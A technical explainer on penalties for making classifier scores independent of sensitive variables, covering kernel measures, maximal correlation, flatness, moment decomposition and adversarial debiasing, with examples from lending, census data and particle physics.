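A kernel k(s, s′) measures how similar two scores are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(s − s′)²/2σ²), which is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses it to compare two groups:

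MMD² = E[k(S₀, S₀′)] + E[k(S₁, S₁′)] − 2E[k(S₀, S₁)].

Each of the first two terms is the average similarity between two people in the same group, and the last term compares people from different groups. If the groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same. With the kernel k(s, s′) = ss′, the MMD is the difference in average scores.

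The size of the penalty therefore depends on the bandwidth σ. In the example with scores of 0.5 in group 0 and 0.1 or 0.9 in group 1, a bandwidth of 0.2 gives a squared MMD of 1.23. A bandwidth of 10 gives 0.000002, because nearly all pairs of scores then count as equally similar. The guarantee still holds, but the penalty is far too small to affect training.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends this to any kind of Z by using a second kernel, l, for the sensitive variable:

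HSIC = E[k(S, S′) l(Z, Z′)] + E[k(S, S′)] E[l(Z, Z′)] − 2E[k(S, S′) l(Z, Z″)].

This is the formula for squared distance covariance with similarities in place of distances, and the same substitution gives the calculation on a batch.

### How kernels and distances are related

Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that the resemblance is exact. Every suitable kernel defines a distance,

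ρ(s, s′) = k(s, s) + k(s′, s′) − 2k(s, s′),

and if one uses such distances for both variables, the squared distance covariance is four times the HSIC. To see why, substitute this expression into the formula for distance covariance. Terms such as k(s, s) depend on only one person, and they cancel across the formula's three parts. What remains is the product of −2k and −2l, which is 4kl.

Ordinary distance covariance is HSIC with the kernel ½(|s| + |s′| − |s − s′|), which defines the distance |s − s′|. Conversely, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is distance covariance with a distance that never exceeds 2. This helps with outliers, because a billionaire is at most 2 away from everyone else and, with a suitable bandwidth, the differences among other people still affect the penalty.

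HSIC with a different kernel may also detect patterns that distance correlation nearly misses. The earlier score that alternates across ten bands of Z has a distance correlation of 0.03, whereas HSIC gives 0.19 when it uses a Gaussian kernel for Z with a bandwidth of 0.02 and is normalised in the same way. This narrow bandwidth makes HSIC less sensitive to broad patterns, and the value for a score with only two bands falls from 0.79 to 0.26. It also adds bias, raising the average value for independent variables from about 1.6/n to 5.3/n.

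*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) follows the common practice of basing the bandwidth on the median distance between examples. In the ten-band example, the bandwidth would be 0.29 and the normalised HSIC would be about 0.02, lower than the distance correlation. A developer who worries about narrow patterns therefore has to choose the bandwidth deliberately instead of using this default.

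### The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence

Liu and colleagues propose a penalty based on a different comparison of two densities, p and q:

D(p, q) = −ln [(∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²)].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the fraction is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the two densities are the same. The estimate uses the same three averages as MMD. If A and B are the average similarities within the two groups and C is the average similarity between them, then

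MMD² = A + B − 2C, while D = ln A + ln B − 2 ln C.

If we picture each group's distribution as an arrow, MMD measures the distance between the tips, and the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence depends only on the angle between the arrows. In the example above, with a bandwidth of 0.2, the divergence is 3.3.

Liu and colleagues argue that the new penalty, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, is better partly because it is "tighter". They prove that for normal distributions it is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions. This is weak evidence, because λ rescales the penalty anyway, so a smaller value is not in itself better. The inequality also guarantees only that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is small when the Kullback-Leibler divergence is small, not the reverse. For normal distributions with equal variances, the two are identical.

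The case for the penalty therefore rests on their experiments, where it usually did well but was not always the best. On the Adult data, a mutual information penalty left the smallest parity gap between men and women, though with somewhat lower accuracy. Neural networks evidently do not always use the patterns that a comparison of averages misses.

### Maximal correlation

The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi maximal correlation is the largest Pearson correlation one can get by transforming both variables:

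HGR(S, Z) = max corr(f(S), g(Z)) over all functions f and g.

The maximal correlation is zero only when S and Z are independent, as *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes. It applies to both discrete and continuous variables. For the three jets, squaring the centred mass gives a correlation of 1 with the score. The maximal correlation is also 1 for the score with ten bands, because g can be chosen to match the bands.

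The best functions are hard to find from a batch of data. If all the scores and all the values of Z in the batch are different, some pair of functions always reaches a correlation of 1, even if the variables are independent. Every practical estimate therefore has to restrict the functions or smooth the data. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) describes one method that tries random transformations of the ranks and takes the combination with the highest correlation.

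Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, avoid the search by penalising an upper bound:

HGR² ≤ Σ p(s, z)² / (p(s) p(z)) − 1.

The derivation of the bound starts by dividing each entry p(s, z) of the joint distribution by √(p(s) p(z)). The singular values of the resulting table measure how strongly matched pairs of functions, one of S and one of Z, are correlated. The largest is always 1, for a pair of constants, and the next is the maximal correlation. The squares of all the singular values add up to the sum in the formula, so subtracting 1 leaves the squared maximal correlation plus the squares of any smaller singular values. If Z has two values, there are no smaller singular values and the bound is exact. In training, one estimates the densities from each batch by smoothing.

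*Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) instead uses a form of adversarial training, in which neural networks are trained to find f and g while the classifier is trained to lower the correlation.

Maximal correlation also doesn't depend on how far apart the groups' scores are. If everyone in group 0 scores 0.500 and everyone in group 1 scores 0.501, the maximal correlation is 1, because the score reveals the group perfectly. This is appropriate if someone might later process the scores in unknown ways, but excessive if the scores will only be compared with a fixed threshold of 0.7.

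### Comparing the score across bins of mass

Physicists can divide the background jets into bins by mass and compare the distributions of scores directly. Let F_m(s) be the share of jets in bin m with scores up to s, F(s) the same share among all background jets, and b_m the fraction of background jets in the bin. The flatness penalty of Rogozhnikov and colleagues is

D = Σ_m b_m ∫ |F_m(s) − F(s)|² ds.

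If flatness is zero, every threshold accepts the same share of every bin. With two groups in place of the bins, flatness equals π₀π₁ times the squared parity gap averaged over all thresholds. This product is also the squared distance covariance divided by 4π₀π₁, so for a binary Z the two penalties differ only by a constant factor. Like unnormalised distance covariance, flatness has the weakness that it falls when all the scores move closer together.

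*Enhancing searches for resonances with machine learning and moment decomposition* (Kitouni, Nachman and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that the background can stay smooth even when the classifier's output depends on mass. Suppose there are 1,000 background jets at each of 60, 80 and 100 GeV, and a threshold accepts 10%, 20% and 30% of them, leaving 100, 200 and 300 jets. Interpolating between the outer two correctly gives 200, so there is no false signal despite the strong dependence on mass. If the threshold instead accepts 10%, 30% and 10%, interpolation gives 100 jets at 80 GeV where there are really 300, and the extra 200 look like a new particle.

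Their penalty, moment decomposition, compares each bin with a polynomial in the mass instead of with a constant:

D = Σ_m ∫ |F_m(s) − [c₀(s) + c₁(s) P₁(m) + … + c_ℓ(s) P_ℓ(m)]|² ds.

The method first rescales the mass to lie between −1 and 1. The P's are Legendre polynomials, such as P₁(m) = m and P₂(m) = (3m² − 1)/2, and the coefficients come from weighted averages of F_m over the bins. The analyst chooses the degree ℓ. Degree 0 requires independence, degree 1 allows a linear dependence on mass, and degree 2 allows a quadratic one. A quadratic could still rise and fall, but its slope, c₁ + 3c₂m, cannot change sign within the mass range if 3|c₂| ≤ |c₁|. The software can enforce this condition and can also limit the linear slope.

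Kitouni and colleagues used an artificial example to show why the extra freedom helps. They mixed two backgrounds, one that was easy to recognise and common at high masses, and one that resembled the signal and was common at low masses. An independent classifier had to accept both at the same rate, so it kept background that it could easily have rejected. With degree 1, the classifier rejected more of the easy background and performed as well as the best classifier without mass information. On simulated W bosons, they estimated that degrees 1 and 2 would make a search 10–20% more sensitive than penalties that require independence, without creating false signals.

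The gradient is simple to compute. Changing one score moves a single step in its bin's cumulative curve, so for degree 0 the gradient depends only on the difference between the curves at that score. If the bin has more jets below that score than the average bin, training raises the score. The calculation needs memory proportional to n times the number of bins, instead of n². But each bin needs enough jets, and Kitouni and colleagues used batches of 10–20% of the training data. Once the analyst has fixed the bins and the degree, λ is the only setting to tune. *Decorrelation with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (Klein and Golling, 2022) mentions this as an advantage that moment decomposition shares with distance correlation.

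### Choosing a penalty

In this table, n is the number of examples in a batch, and the guarantees refer to the whole population.

| Penalty | What zero guarantees | Types of Z | Tuning besides λ | Cost per batch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages, covariance | Equal averages, or zero correlation | Two groups, continuous | None | n | Misses differences in shape |
| Mutual information from averages | Equal average predictions | Categories | None | n | Same, and biased with many classes and groups |
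| MMD | Same distribution in both groups | Two groups | Kernel, bandwidth | n² | Sensitive to bandwidth |
| HSIC | Independence | Any | Two kernels and bandwidths | n² | Sensitive to bandwidth |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | Same distribution in both groups | Two groups, extendable to more | Bandwidth | n² | Sensitive to bandwidth |
| Maximal correlation | Independence | Any | Smoothing, or extra networks | n × grid points, or extra training steps | Hard to estimate from a batch |
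| Flatness | Same distribution in every bin | Categories, or continuous in bins | Bins | About n × bins | Misses patterns within a bin |
| Moment decomposition | Dependence no more complex than the chosen polynomial | Continuous in bins | Bins, degree | About n × integration steps | Needs large batches |
| Distance correlation | Independence | Any | None | n² | Weak on narrow patterns |

For a binary Z, flatness and distance correlation are good defaults because neither needs a bandwidth and both relate directly to the parity gap. Distance correlation is safer if the scores tend to shrink together during training. A lender that already knows its threshold can give more weight to the flatness integral near that threshold, an option Kitouni and colleagues mention for their own penalty. The difference in averages is a reasonable first attempt if someone then checks the actual decisions.

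When Z has many categories, how a penalty treats small groups matters most. HSIC with a similarity of 1 within a category and 0 otherwise weights each group's difference from the population by the square of the group's share, as does distance covariance with equally distant categories. A group with 5% of the people therefore counts a hundredth as much as a group with 50%. In flatness, it counts a tenth as much. Flatness can also weight every group equally if the batches contain enough people from the smallest group.

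The categories used in training also have to include the cases that matter. Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, trained a classifier to be independent of which of two simulation programs, Pythia or Herwig, had produced a jet. This halved the roughly 40% difference in its performance between the two programs, but hardly changed the difference between Pythia and a third program, Sherpa. They used an adversary but expect the same result from any of these penalties.

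For a continuous Z such as age or income, distance correlation is the simplest choice. HSIC with a narrow bandwidth is better if the score might vary with Z over small ranges, and maximal correlation is better if others will transform the scores. Moment decomposition with a degree above 0 suits searches for new particles, where the concern is a false bump in the data. It does not suit a lender, because it allows the acceptance rate to rise steadily with age, so the lender would still treat old and young applicants differently.

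## Training against an adversary that guesses the variable

The penalties described so far use a fixed formula to measure how much the score S depends on the sensitive variable Z. Adversarial training replaces the formula with a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict Z from S while the classifier trains. A flexible adversary can detect almost any pattern, and it needs no kernel or bandwidth. But the penalty changes whenever the adversary does, which makes training much harder to control.

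### The two-player objective

For each score s, the adversary gives a probability r(z | s) to every possible value of Z. Its loss is the cross-entropy

L_A = E[−ln r(Z | S)].

Training adjusts the adversary to make L_A small. It adjusts the classifier to make

L_Y − λL_A

small, where L_Y is the classification loss and λ is the penalty weight. The classifier therefore benefits when the adversary's predictions get worse.

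For a given classifier, the best adversary reports the true probability of each value of Z given the score. Its loss is then the conditional entropy H(Z | S), the uncertainty about Z that remains once the score is known. If the score carries no information, this equals the full entropy H(Z). The difference between the two is the mutual information I(S; Z), so against the best adversary the classifier minimises

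L_Y − λH(Z | S) = L_Y + λI(S; Z) − λH(Z).

The last term depends only on the data, so the classifier cannot change it. Dropping it leaves the general recipe, with mutual information as the measure of dependence.

This is the full mutual information, unlike the penalties that estimate it from average scores. In the earlier example where one group scored 0.5 and the other 0.1 or 0.9, those penalties were zero, but the best adversary identifies everyone's group, so its loss is 0 and the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69.

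A weaker adversary has a higher loss than H(Z | S), so H(Z) − L_A underestimates the mutual information. If the adversary in this example is a logistic regression on the score, its best prediction is a 50% chance of being in group 1 for everyone, because the groups' average scores are equal. The estimated dependence is then zero. A hidden layer would let the adversary separate middle scores from extreme ones.

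Even a large gap between the groups' acceptance rates changes the adversary's loss very little. Rule A in the lending example accepted 45% of one group and 65% of the other. An adversary that knows only the decision can reduce its loss from 0.693 to 0.673, so this 20-point parity gap adds only 0.02 to the penalty. A 5-point gap would add about 0.001. These small penalties help explain why Shimmin and colleagues needed a λ of 100.

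In *FairITR*, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) analyse an objective that weights both groups equally, whatever their size. With the best adversary, this objective penalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which equals the mutual information in a population where the groups are equally large. The loss they actually train with averages over people, so the larger group has more weight.

### Gradient reversal and alternating updates

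Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to find how each adjustable number affects the loss. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) insert a gradient reversal layer in front of the adversary. This layer passes its input on unchanged in the forward pass but multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation.

The software can then minimise the ordinary sum L_Y + L_A. If W stands for the classifier's weights, U for the adversary's and η for the step size, each step makes two changes:

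- U ← U − η ∂L_A/∂U
- W ← W − η (∂L_Y/∂W − λ ∂L_A/∂W)

Without the gradient reversal, training would make the score more informative about Z. No real function returns its input unchanged and also has a slope of −λ, but common software lets the programmer define the forward and backward passes separately. The technique remains popular. For example, *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses it in a network that predicts hiring scores from biographies, with one branch for the score and another for gender.

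Gradient reversal updates the classifier and the adversary at the same time. Louppe and colleagues instead hold the classifier fixed while the adversary takes K steps, each on a new batch, and then hold the adversary fixed while the classifier takes one step. The link to mutual information assumes the best possible adversary, and a larger K brings the trained adversary closer to that ideal.

They prove that if L_Y − L_A reaches its lower bound, H(Y | X) − H(Z), the classifier is both as accurate as possible and independent of Z. When accuracy and independence conflict, no classifier reaches this bound, so they introduce λ to balance the two. They do not prove that alternating updates converge when K is finite.

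In their artificial test, Z shifted the centre of one of two classes. They started from a classifier already trained in the ordinary way. The classification loss rose at first as the score became less dependent on Z, then fell again while the adversary's loss approached 1.419, the entropy of Z. The score's distributions at different values of Z, clearly different at first, became almost identical.

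They also trained a jet classifier to be independent of pileup, the extra collisions that happen at the same time as the one being studied. A measure of the search's sensitivity peaked at about 7 without the adversary and at 7.8 with λ = 10. With λ = 500, the peak was lower than with λ = 10 because the classifier had lost too much accuracy.

### What the adversary receives and predicts

The adversary's inputs and training examples determine which kind of independence the classifier learns. Zhang and colleagues give the rules for the first three conditions below, and physicists use the fourth. The last column shows the loss of an adversary that learns nothing from the score, on Zhang and colleagues' test portion of the Adult census data, with sex as Z.

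| Condition | Adversary's inputs | Examples it trains on | Loss if the score is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Score | All | 0.636 |
| Equalized odds | Score and label | All | 0.611 |
| Equality of opportunity | Score | Label 1 only | 0.429 |
| Independence among background cases | Score | Label 0 only | 0.668 |

Under equalized odds, the adversary can predict sex somewhat from the label alone, because more men than women have high incomes. An adversary loss of 0.611 is therefore a complete success, although under demographic parity the same loss would indicate that some dependence remains. To enforce independence only for background jets, Shimmin and colleagues gave signal jets zero weight in the adversary's loss.

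Giving the adversary another input changes the independence condition again. Kasieczka and Shih also gave their adversary the jet's momentum, so the classifier had to remove information about mass among jets with the same momentum. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) describes a method for making the prediction errors, rather than the predictions, uncorrelated with a chosen variable, because correlated errors would bias later analyses that use the predictions as data.

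If Z is continuous, the adversary has to predict a distribution. Shimmin and colleagues divided the jet mass into ten bins, each with a tenth of the background, and had the adversary predict the bin. Louppe and colleagues used a mixture of five normal distributions. Kasieczka and Shih used twenty, so their adversary needed 60 outputs for the means, variances and relative sizes.

An adversary that minimises squared error is simpler but can miss strong dependence, because it only learns to predict the average of Z for each score. For the three jets in the first section, the average mass is 80 GeV at either score, so even the most flexible adversary of this kind cannot detect the dependence. An adversary with a separate bin for each mass can use the score to reduce its cross-entropy from 1.10 to 0.46.

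This matters to users of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness library. Its version of Zhang and colleagues' method uses squared error for continuous sensitive variables, according to the library's guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*. Dividing age or income into categories beforehand avoids the problem.

### The projected update

Zhang and colleagues change the classifier's update. Let g be the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the classifier's weights, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. Each step subtracts a small multiple of

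g − proj_h(g) − αh, where proj_h(g) = (g·h / h·h) h.

The first term, g, reduces the classification loss. The second removes the part of g that lies along h so that, at least for small steps, reducing the classification loss no longer changes the adversary's loss. The third increases the adversary's loss at a rate set by α.

Suppose that g = (1, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the projection, the step subtracts a multiple of (0.5, 1), which lowers the adversary's loss by 0.5 per unit of step size, so the update helps the adversary despite the penalty. With the projection, the step subtracts a multiple of (−0.5, 1), which raises the adversary's loss by 0.5 per unit of step size and still lowers the classification loss by 0.5.

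The formula can also be written as g − λ′h, with

λ′ = α + g·h / h·h.

The projected update is therefore gradient reversal with a weight that adjusts automatically at each step. The weight is above α when improving the predictions would help the adversary, and below α when it would hurt the adversary.

This gives α a different meaning from λ. Ordinary gradient reversal can settle where g = λh, leaving some dependence because removing more would reduce accuracy too much. The projected update cannot settle there, because it always includes a component of size α along h. In theory, then, α controls how quickly the classifier approaches independence, and any positive value leads to the same result. In practice, training is noisy and ends after a limited time, so α does affect the result. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* reports that too low a value failed to remove the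 bias. A developer who wants a deliberate compromise between accuracy and independence would do better to leave out the projection.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues prove that if both models converge, the adversary gains nothing from the score. The proof compares the final models with an adversary that ignores the score and a classifier that gives everyone the same score:

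loss when ignoring the score ≥ final loss ≥ loss on a constant score ≥ loss when ignoring the score.

The first inequality holds because the adversary would otherwise move towards ignoring the score. The second holds because the classifier would otherwise move towards a constant score. The third holds because the adversary can do no better with a constant score than by ignoring it. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all the losses are equal. If the adversary is also flexible enough to be the best possible one, the score is independent of Z.

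The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the classifier's, so neither can get stuck at a local optimum that is not global. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of neural networks do not satisfy this assumption. A logistic regression adversary has a convex loss when the scores are fixed, but an adversary with hidden layers generally does not. A small step by the classifier towards a constant score may at first help the adversary, so training can stop while the score still depends on Z. The theorem also assumes that training converges, but Zhang and colleagues call the method "often touchy" because poor settings make it diverge quickly.

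Adversarial training does work in the made-up population from the first section when the classifier and the adversary are both logistic regressions. The trained classifier gives r a negative weight and accepts when u − r is above −1, which is the most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity. A simple adversary is enough here because u has the same variance in both groups, so once the average scores match, the whole distributions match too.

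### The 2018 Adult experiment

Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds between women and men. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. They published the number of correct and incorrect predictions for each sex, from which one can calculate the following:

| | Women, ordinary | Women, adversarial | Men, ordinary | Men, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
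| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| Predicted to earn over $50,000 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The error rates became nearly equal, but mostly because the predictions got worse. The classifier found only two more of the 590 high-earning women, but wrongly labelled another 193 women as high earners. It also missed 222 more high-earning men. Of the 249 additional errors, 191 were about women, who made up a third of the test data. If the predictions had decided who got a loan, women would have received more loans, but almost all of the additional ones would have gone to low earners.

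Neither of the remaining differences in error rates was statistically significant. But there were so few high-earning women that the test could easily have missed a 4-point difference in true positive rates.

The classifier was a logistic regression, so the experiment provides little evidence about deep networks. The adversary was nearly as simple. It first multiplied the score's log-odds by a learned number of at least 1, which could push scores close to 0 or 1 and so let the adversary respond to the decision at a threshold of one half. It then combined the result with the label.

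In the published formula, the label is always multiplied by the sharpened score. When the score is close to 0, the adversary gets almost no information about the label. The classifier can therefore raise the adversary's loss just by lowering scores. Anyone reusing the design should give the label its own term.

### Why training is unstable

Ordinary training minimizes a loss, but adversarial training has to find a saddle point, where the loss is lowest with respect to the classifier's parameters and highest with respect to the adversary's. Following the gradients does not necessarily lead there.

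A game with two numbers shows how this training can fail to converge. Let a be how far the scores lean towards group 1, and b the weight the adversary gives to the score. Suppose the adversary's loss is −ab. At each step, the adversary adds ηa to b and the classifier subtracts ηb from a, where η is the step size. The solution is a = b = 0, but if both update at the same time, each step multiplies a² + b² by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the pair is twelve times as far from the solution after 500 steps. The classifier corrects the lean and overshoots, the adversary reverses its guesses, and the cycle repeats with larger swings. If they take turns, the swings stay about the same size.

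Now suppose the adversary's loss is b²/2 − ab and the adversary always reaches its best response, b = a. Its loss is then −a²/2, so the classifier only has to minimise a²/2, which ordinary gradient descent does easily. Most remedies are therefore designed to keep the adversary close to its best response.

An adversary that lags behind the classifier also gives the classifier the wrong goal. Kasieczka and Shih point out that the classifier's total loss has no lower limit. With two groups of equal size, an adversary that assigns 50% probability to each group has a loss of 0.69, but one that assigns 99% to the wrong group has a loss of 4.6. The classifier can therefore reduce its total loss more by making an outdated adversary assign high probability to the wrong group than by removing the dependence.

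The adversary's loss is therefore a useful diagnostic. If it rises above the value for an uninformative score, the adversary has fallen behind the classifier. If it stays well below that value, the score still depends on Z. A loss close to that value could mean that the score is independent of Z or that the adversary is too weak to detect the dependence, and telling which requires training a probe afterwards.

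The adversary can also be too confident when it is right. When it gives 99% probability to the correct group, a small change to the classifier's score barely changes the adversary's loss, so the classifier receives almost no gradient. Ganin and Lempitsky tried training the classifier to make the adversary predict the wrong group, which gives stronger gradients when the adversary is this confident, but it did not significantly improve results.

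Training can also collapse to a constant score, from which no adversary can guess the sensitive variable. Fairlearn describes this as a real problem on the Adult data. In its first example, with default settings, the classifier predicts a low income for 98% of women and 48% of men. This 49-point gap is more than twice the gap in the labels. After tuning, the figures are 74% of women and 87% of men, with an accuracy of 80%. A developer who looked only at the size of the gap would see it fall to 13 points and miss that it had changed direction. The classifier now predicts high incomes for women twice as often as for men.

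Results also vary between runs. When Liu and colleagues trained with an adversary on the Adult data, the parity gap was 16.3 ± 7.5 points. A larger penalty weight can make training unstable and reduce both accuracy and fairness. *When Popularity Fails* (2026), which trains a recommender system against adversaries, reports that this happened at a weight of 0.1, while 0.001 worked well.

### A training schedule in three phases

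Kasieczka and Shih publish the full schedule that they used for their adversarial comparison. It trains the classifier alone, then the adversary alone, and finally both together:

| Phase | What trains | Small network | Network for jet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classifier | 200 passes, rate 0.01 | 45 passes, rate 0.0001 |
| 2 | Adversary, with the classifier fixed | 20 passes, rate 0.05 | 30 passes, rate 0.0005 |
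| 3 | Both | 200 passes, classifier 0.000003, adversary 0.0001 | 25 passes, classifier 0.000001, adversary 0.001 |

One pass covers all the training data once. The learning rates are initial values, and most of them decay gradually. Each batch contained 8,192 jets for the small network and 1,000 for the image network.

The first phase produces a useful classifier to constrain. In the second, the adversary learns how the score depends on mass before the classifier is adjusted in response. The amount by which the adversary's loss has fallen below H(Z) then gives a baseline estimate of how strongly the unconstrained score depends on mass. In the third phase, the adversary's learning rate is 33 times the classifier's for the small network and 1,000 times for the image network, so the classifier changes slowly enough for the adversary to adapt.

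Kasieczka and Shih found these settings by hand, so other data may need different ones. The differences between the settings for their two networks show how much retuning a new classifier may need.

### Other remedies

Shimmin and colleagues used a shorter head start of 100 adversary updates, then trained the adversary with a learning rate of 1.0 and the classifier with a rate of 0.001, because the adversary has to keep adapting as the scores change. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses a smaller ratio of five to one. Gradient reversal still works with different learning rates, as long as the two models have separate optimisers.

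Another remedy is to increase the adversary's influence gradually. Ganin and Lempitsky use

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. The adversary's first guesses are mostly noise, and the low initial weight keeps them from disturbing the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues' first attempts often got stuck closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Increasing the weight α during training, by setting it to √t at step t, helped. They also made the classifier's step size proportional to 1/t to prevent divergence. The product of α and the step size, which scales the classifier's update against the adversary, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. By step 10,000, α has risen to 100, but this product has fallen to a hundredth of its initial value.

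Using several adversaries can detect information about the sensitive variable that a single adversary misses. *EMO-Debias* (2025), which studies speech emotion classifiers, describes a version with three adversaries that all predict the speaker's gender. An extra loss term pushes the adversaries' internal features to be orthogonal, because three copies of the same adversary would add little.

Some speech systems prevent collapse by requiring the network to reconstruct its input from its internal features, according to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026). Features that are the same for everyone can't be used to reconstruct different inputs. But the input also contains information about Z, so the reconstruction term partly counteracts the adversarial training.

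Fairlearn recommends low learning rates, networks with a single hidden layer for some tabular data, and regular checks during training. Its tuned example is set to stop once the parity gap is below 3 points, accuracy is above 80%, and the share of positive predictions is between 1% and 99%, which rules out a model that predicts the same outcome for almost everyone. But the example makes these checks on the test data, which would make the final results look too good. Using a separate validation set would avoid this.

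### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues train a classifier to choose one of several treatments for each person, such as which marketing email to send. Their adversary predicts the sensitive variable Z from the classifier's last hidden layer. This layer usually has more dimensions than the output, which makes it easier to remove information about Z while keeping what is useful. Because adversarial training is unstable, they also penalise the covariance between Z and the outputs.

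In a dataset of 64,000 customers, the sensitive variable was whether someone had bought women's merchandise. A conventional method gave the two groups different mixes of emails, with a disparity of 50 points. Combining the adversary with the penalty reduced the disparity to 5 points, with almost no loss in the share of customers who visited the website. Removing either one left a larger disparity.

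Their proof that the treatments become independent of Z assumes the best possible adversary, but they used a linear one. A linear adversary gains nothing from the features once their averages are the same in each group, even if the distributions still differ. The covariance penalty also compares only averages. The measured disparities are good evidence for these decisions, but the proof does not show that the hidden layer is free of information about Z.

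They also varied the two weights separately. The disparity fell steadily as the weight on the covariance penalty increased. Increasing the adversary's weight reduced the disparity only up to 0.05. Beyond that, the disparity generally grew, probably because training became less stable.

Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, adjust λ automatically. After each pass through the data, they divide the lower of the two groups' acceptance rates by the higher one and compare this ratio with a target:

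λ ← λ + η × (target − ratio) / target,

keeping λ between 0.1 and 1. With a target of 90%, a ratio of 72% and η = 0.1, for example, λ rises by 0.02. If the ratio exceeds the target, λ falls. The rule responds to the actual decisions, so it can notice a gap that the adversary has missed. But raising λ only helps if the adversary's gradient points in a useful direction. In their published algorithm, the adversary trains at the start of each stage and then stays fixed while the classifier changes, which risks exactly the lag described above.

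They tested the method on applications to a computer science department, with low income and being the first in the family to attend college as sensitive variables. They credit the adaptive rule for much of the method's success, but their network also learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, so the comparison with ordinary networks cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the network. Some of the results are also inconsistent. For one model they report an acceptance ratio of 99.7% and a parity gap of 3.7 points, although that ratio implies a gap of at most 0.3 points.

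*Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) keeps an existing classifier and trains a second model to correct its scores. The correction multiplies the log-odds of the original score by a factor that depends on the person's inputs. An adversary predicts Z from the corrected score, and another term in the loss limits the corrections. Unlike most methods that adjust scores after training, this one does not need anyone's group as an input once training is finished. It could suit a lender that has already approved a classifier and wants to change as few decisions as possible.

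*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies gradient reversal to a single network trained on many different tables so that it can make predictions on new ones. Each training task treats a randomly chosen column as the sensitive variable. Fitting a new adversary for every task would be impractical, so one shared branch of the network predicts whichever column the task's examples mark as sensitive. The reversed gradient then penalizes only information about that column, which can remain useful in other tasks.

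## Setting the strength and comparing the methods

A developer who has chosen a condition and a training method still has to decide how strongly to enforce the condition. No formula gives the right penalty weight λ in advance, so developers usually run a sweep. They train the classifier at many values of λ, measure the accuracy and remaining dependence each time, and choose among the results. Comparing two methods requires a sweep of each. A complete comparison also includes post-processing, in which developers train an ordinary classifier and correct its scores afterwards.

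### Why the same λ means different things

λ multiplies the penalty, so its effect depends on the size of the numbers that the penalty produces. Suppose a classifier accepts 45% of one group and 65% of another equally large group, and a second classifier accepts 52.5% and 57.5%. If we treat the decisions themselves as scores of 0 and 1, four of the penalties described earlier take these values:

| Penalty | 20-point gap | 5-point gap | λ at which the 5-point gap adds 0.01 to the loss |
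|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Squared distance correlation | 0.040 | 0.0025 | 4 |
| Mutual information | 0.020 | 0.0013 | 8 |
| Squared distance covariance | 0.010 | 0.0006 | 16 |

The weights in the last column differ by a factor of 80, although each produces the same weighted penalty for the same gap. When the gap falls to a quarter of its size, the difference in averages also falls to a quarter, but the other three penalties fall to about a sixteenth. Those three therefore need a much larger λ to remove the last few points of the gap.

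Researchers search different ranges of λ for different methods. On a single data set, Liu and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 to 1 for a mutual information penalty, from 0.5 to 4 for the difference in averages, and from 0.1 to 1,000 for HSIC. Even for one method, the useful range changes with the network and the data, so a λ from another paper is at most a starting point for a search. In the recommender system of *When Popularity Fails*, an adversary weight of 0.1 made training unstable, whereas Zhao and Gordon got their best result on census data with a weight of 5.

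### Running the sweep

A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the measure of dependence, the acceptable level and the rule for choosing a classifier.
2. Split the data into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Train with λ = 0, then with values that each roughly triple the last, until the accuracy gets close to that of giving everyone the same decision.
4. Repeat every setting with at least five random seeds, which change the network's starting weights and the order of the examples.
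5. Plot accuracy against dependence on the validation set, with one point per run.
6. Apply the rule, and measure the chosen classifier once on the test set.

The number of seeds matters most for adversarial training. In ten runs on the Adult data, the standard deviation of Liu and colleagues' parity gap was 0.9 points for an ordinary network and 7.5 points with an adversary. An average over six such adversarial runs would still have a standard error of about 3 points. Reporting only the best run would be more misleading, because the average gap with the adversary was 16.3 points, but the best of ten runs would typically have a gap of about 5 if the runs follow a normal distribution.

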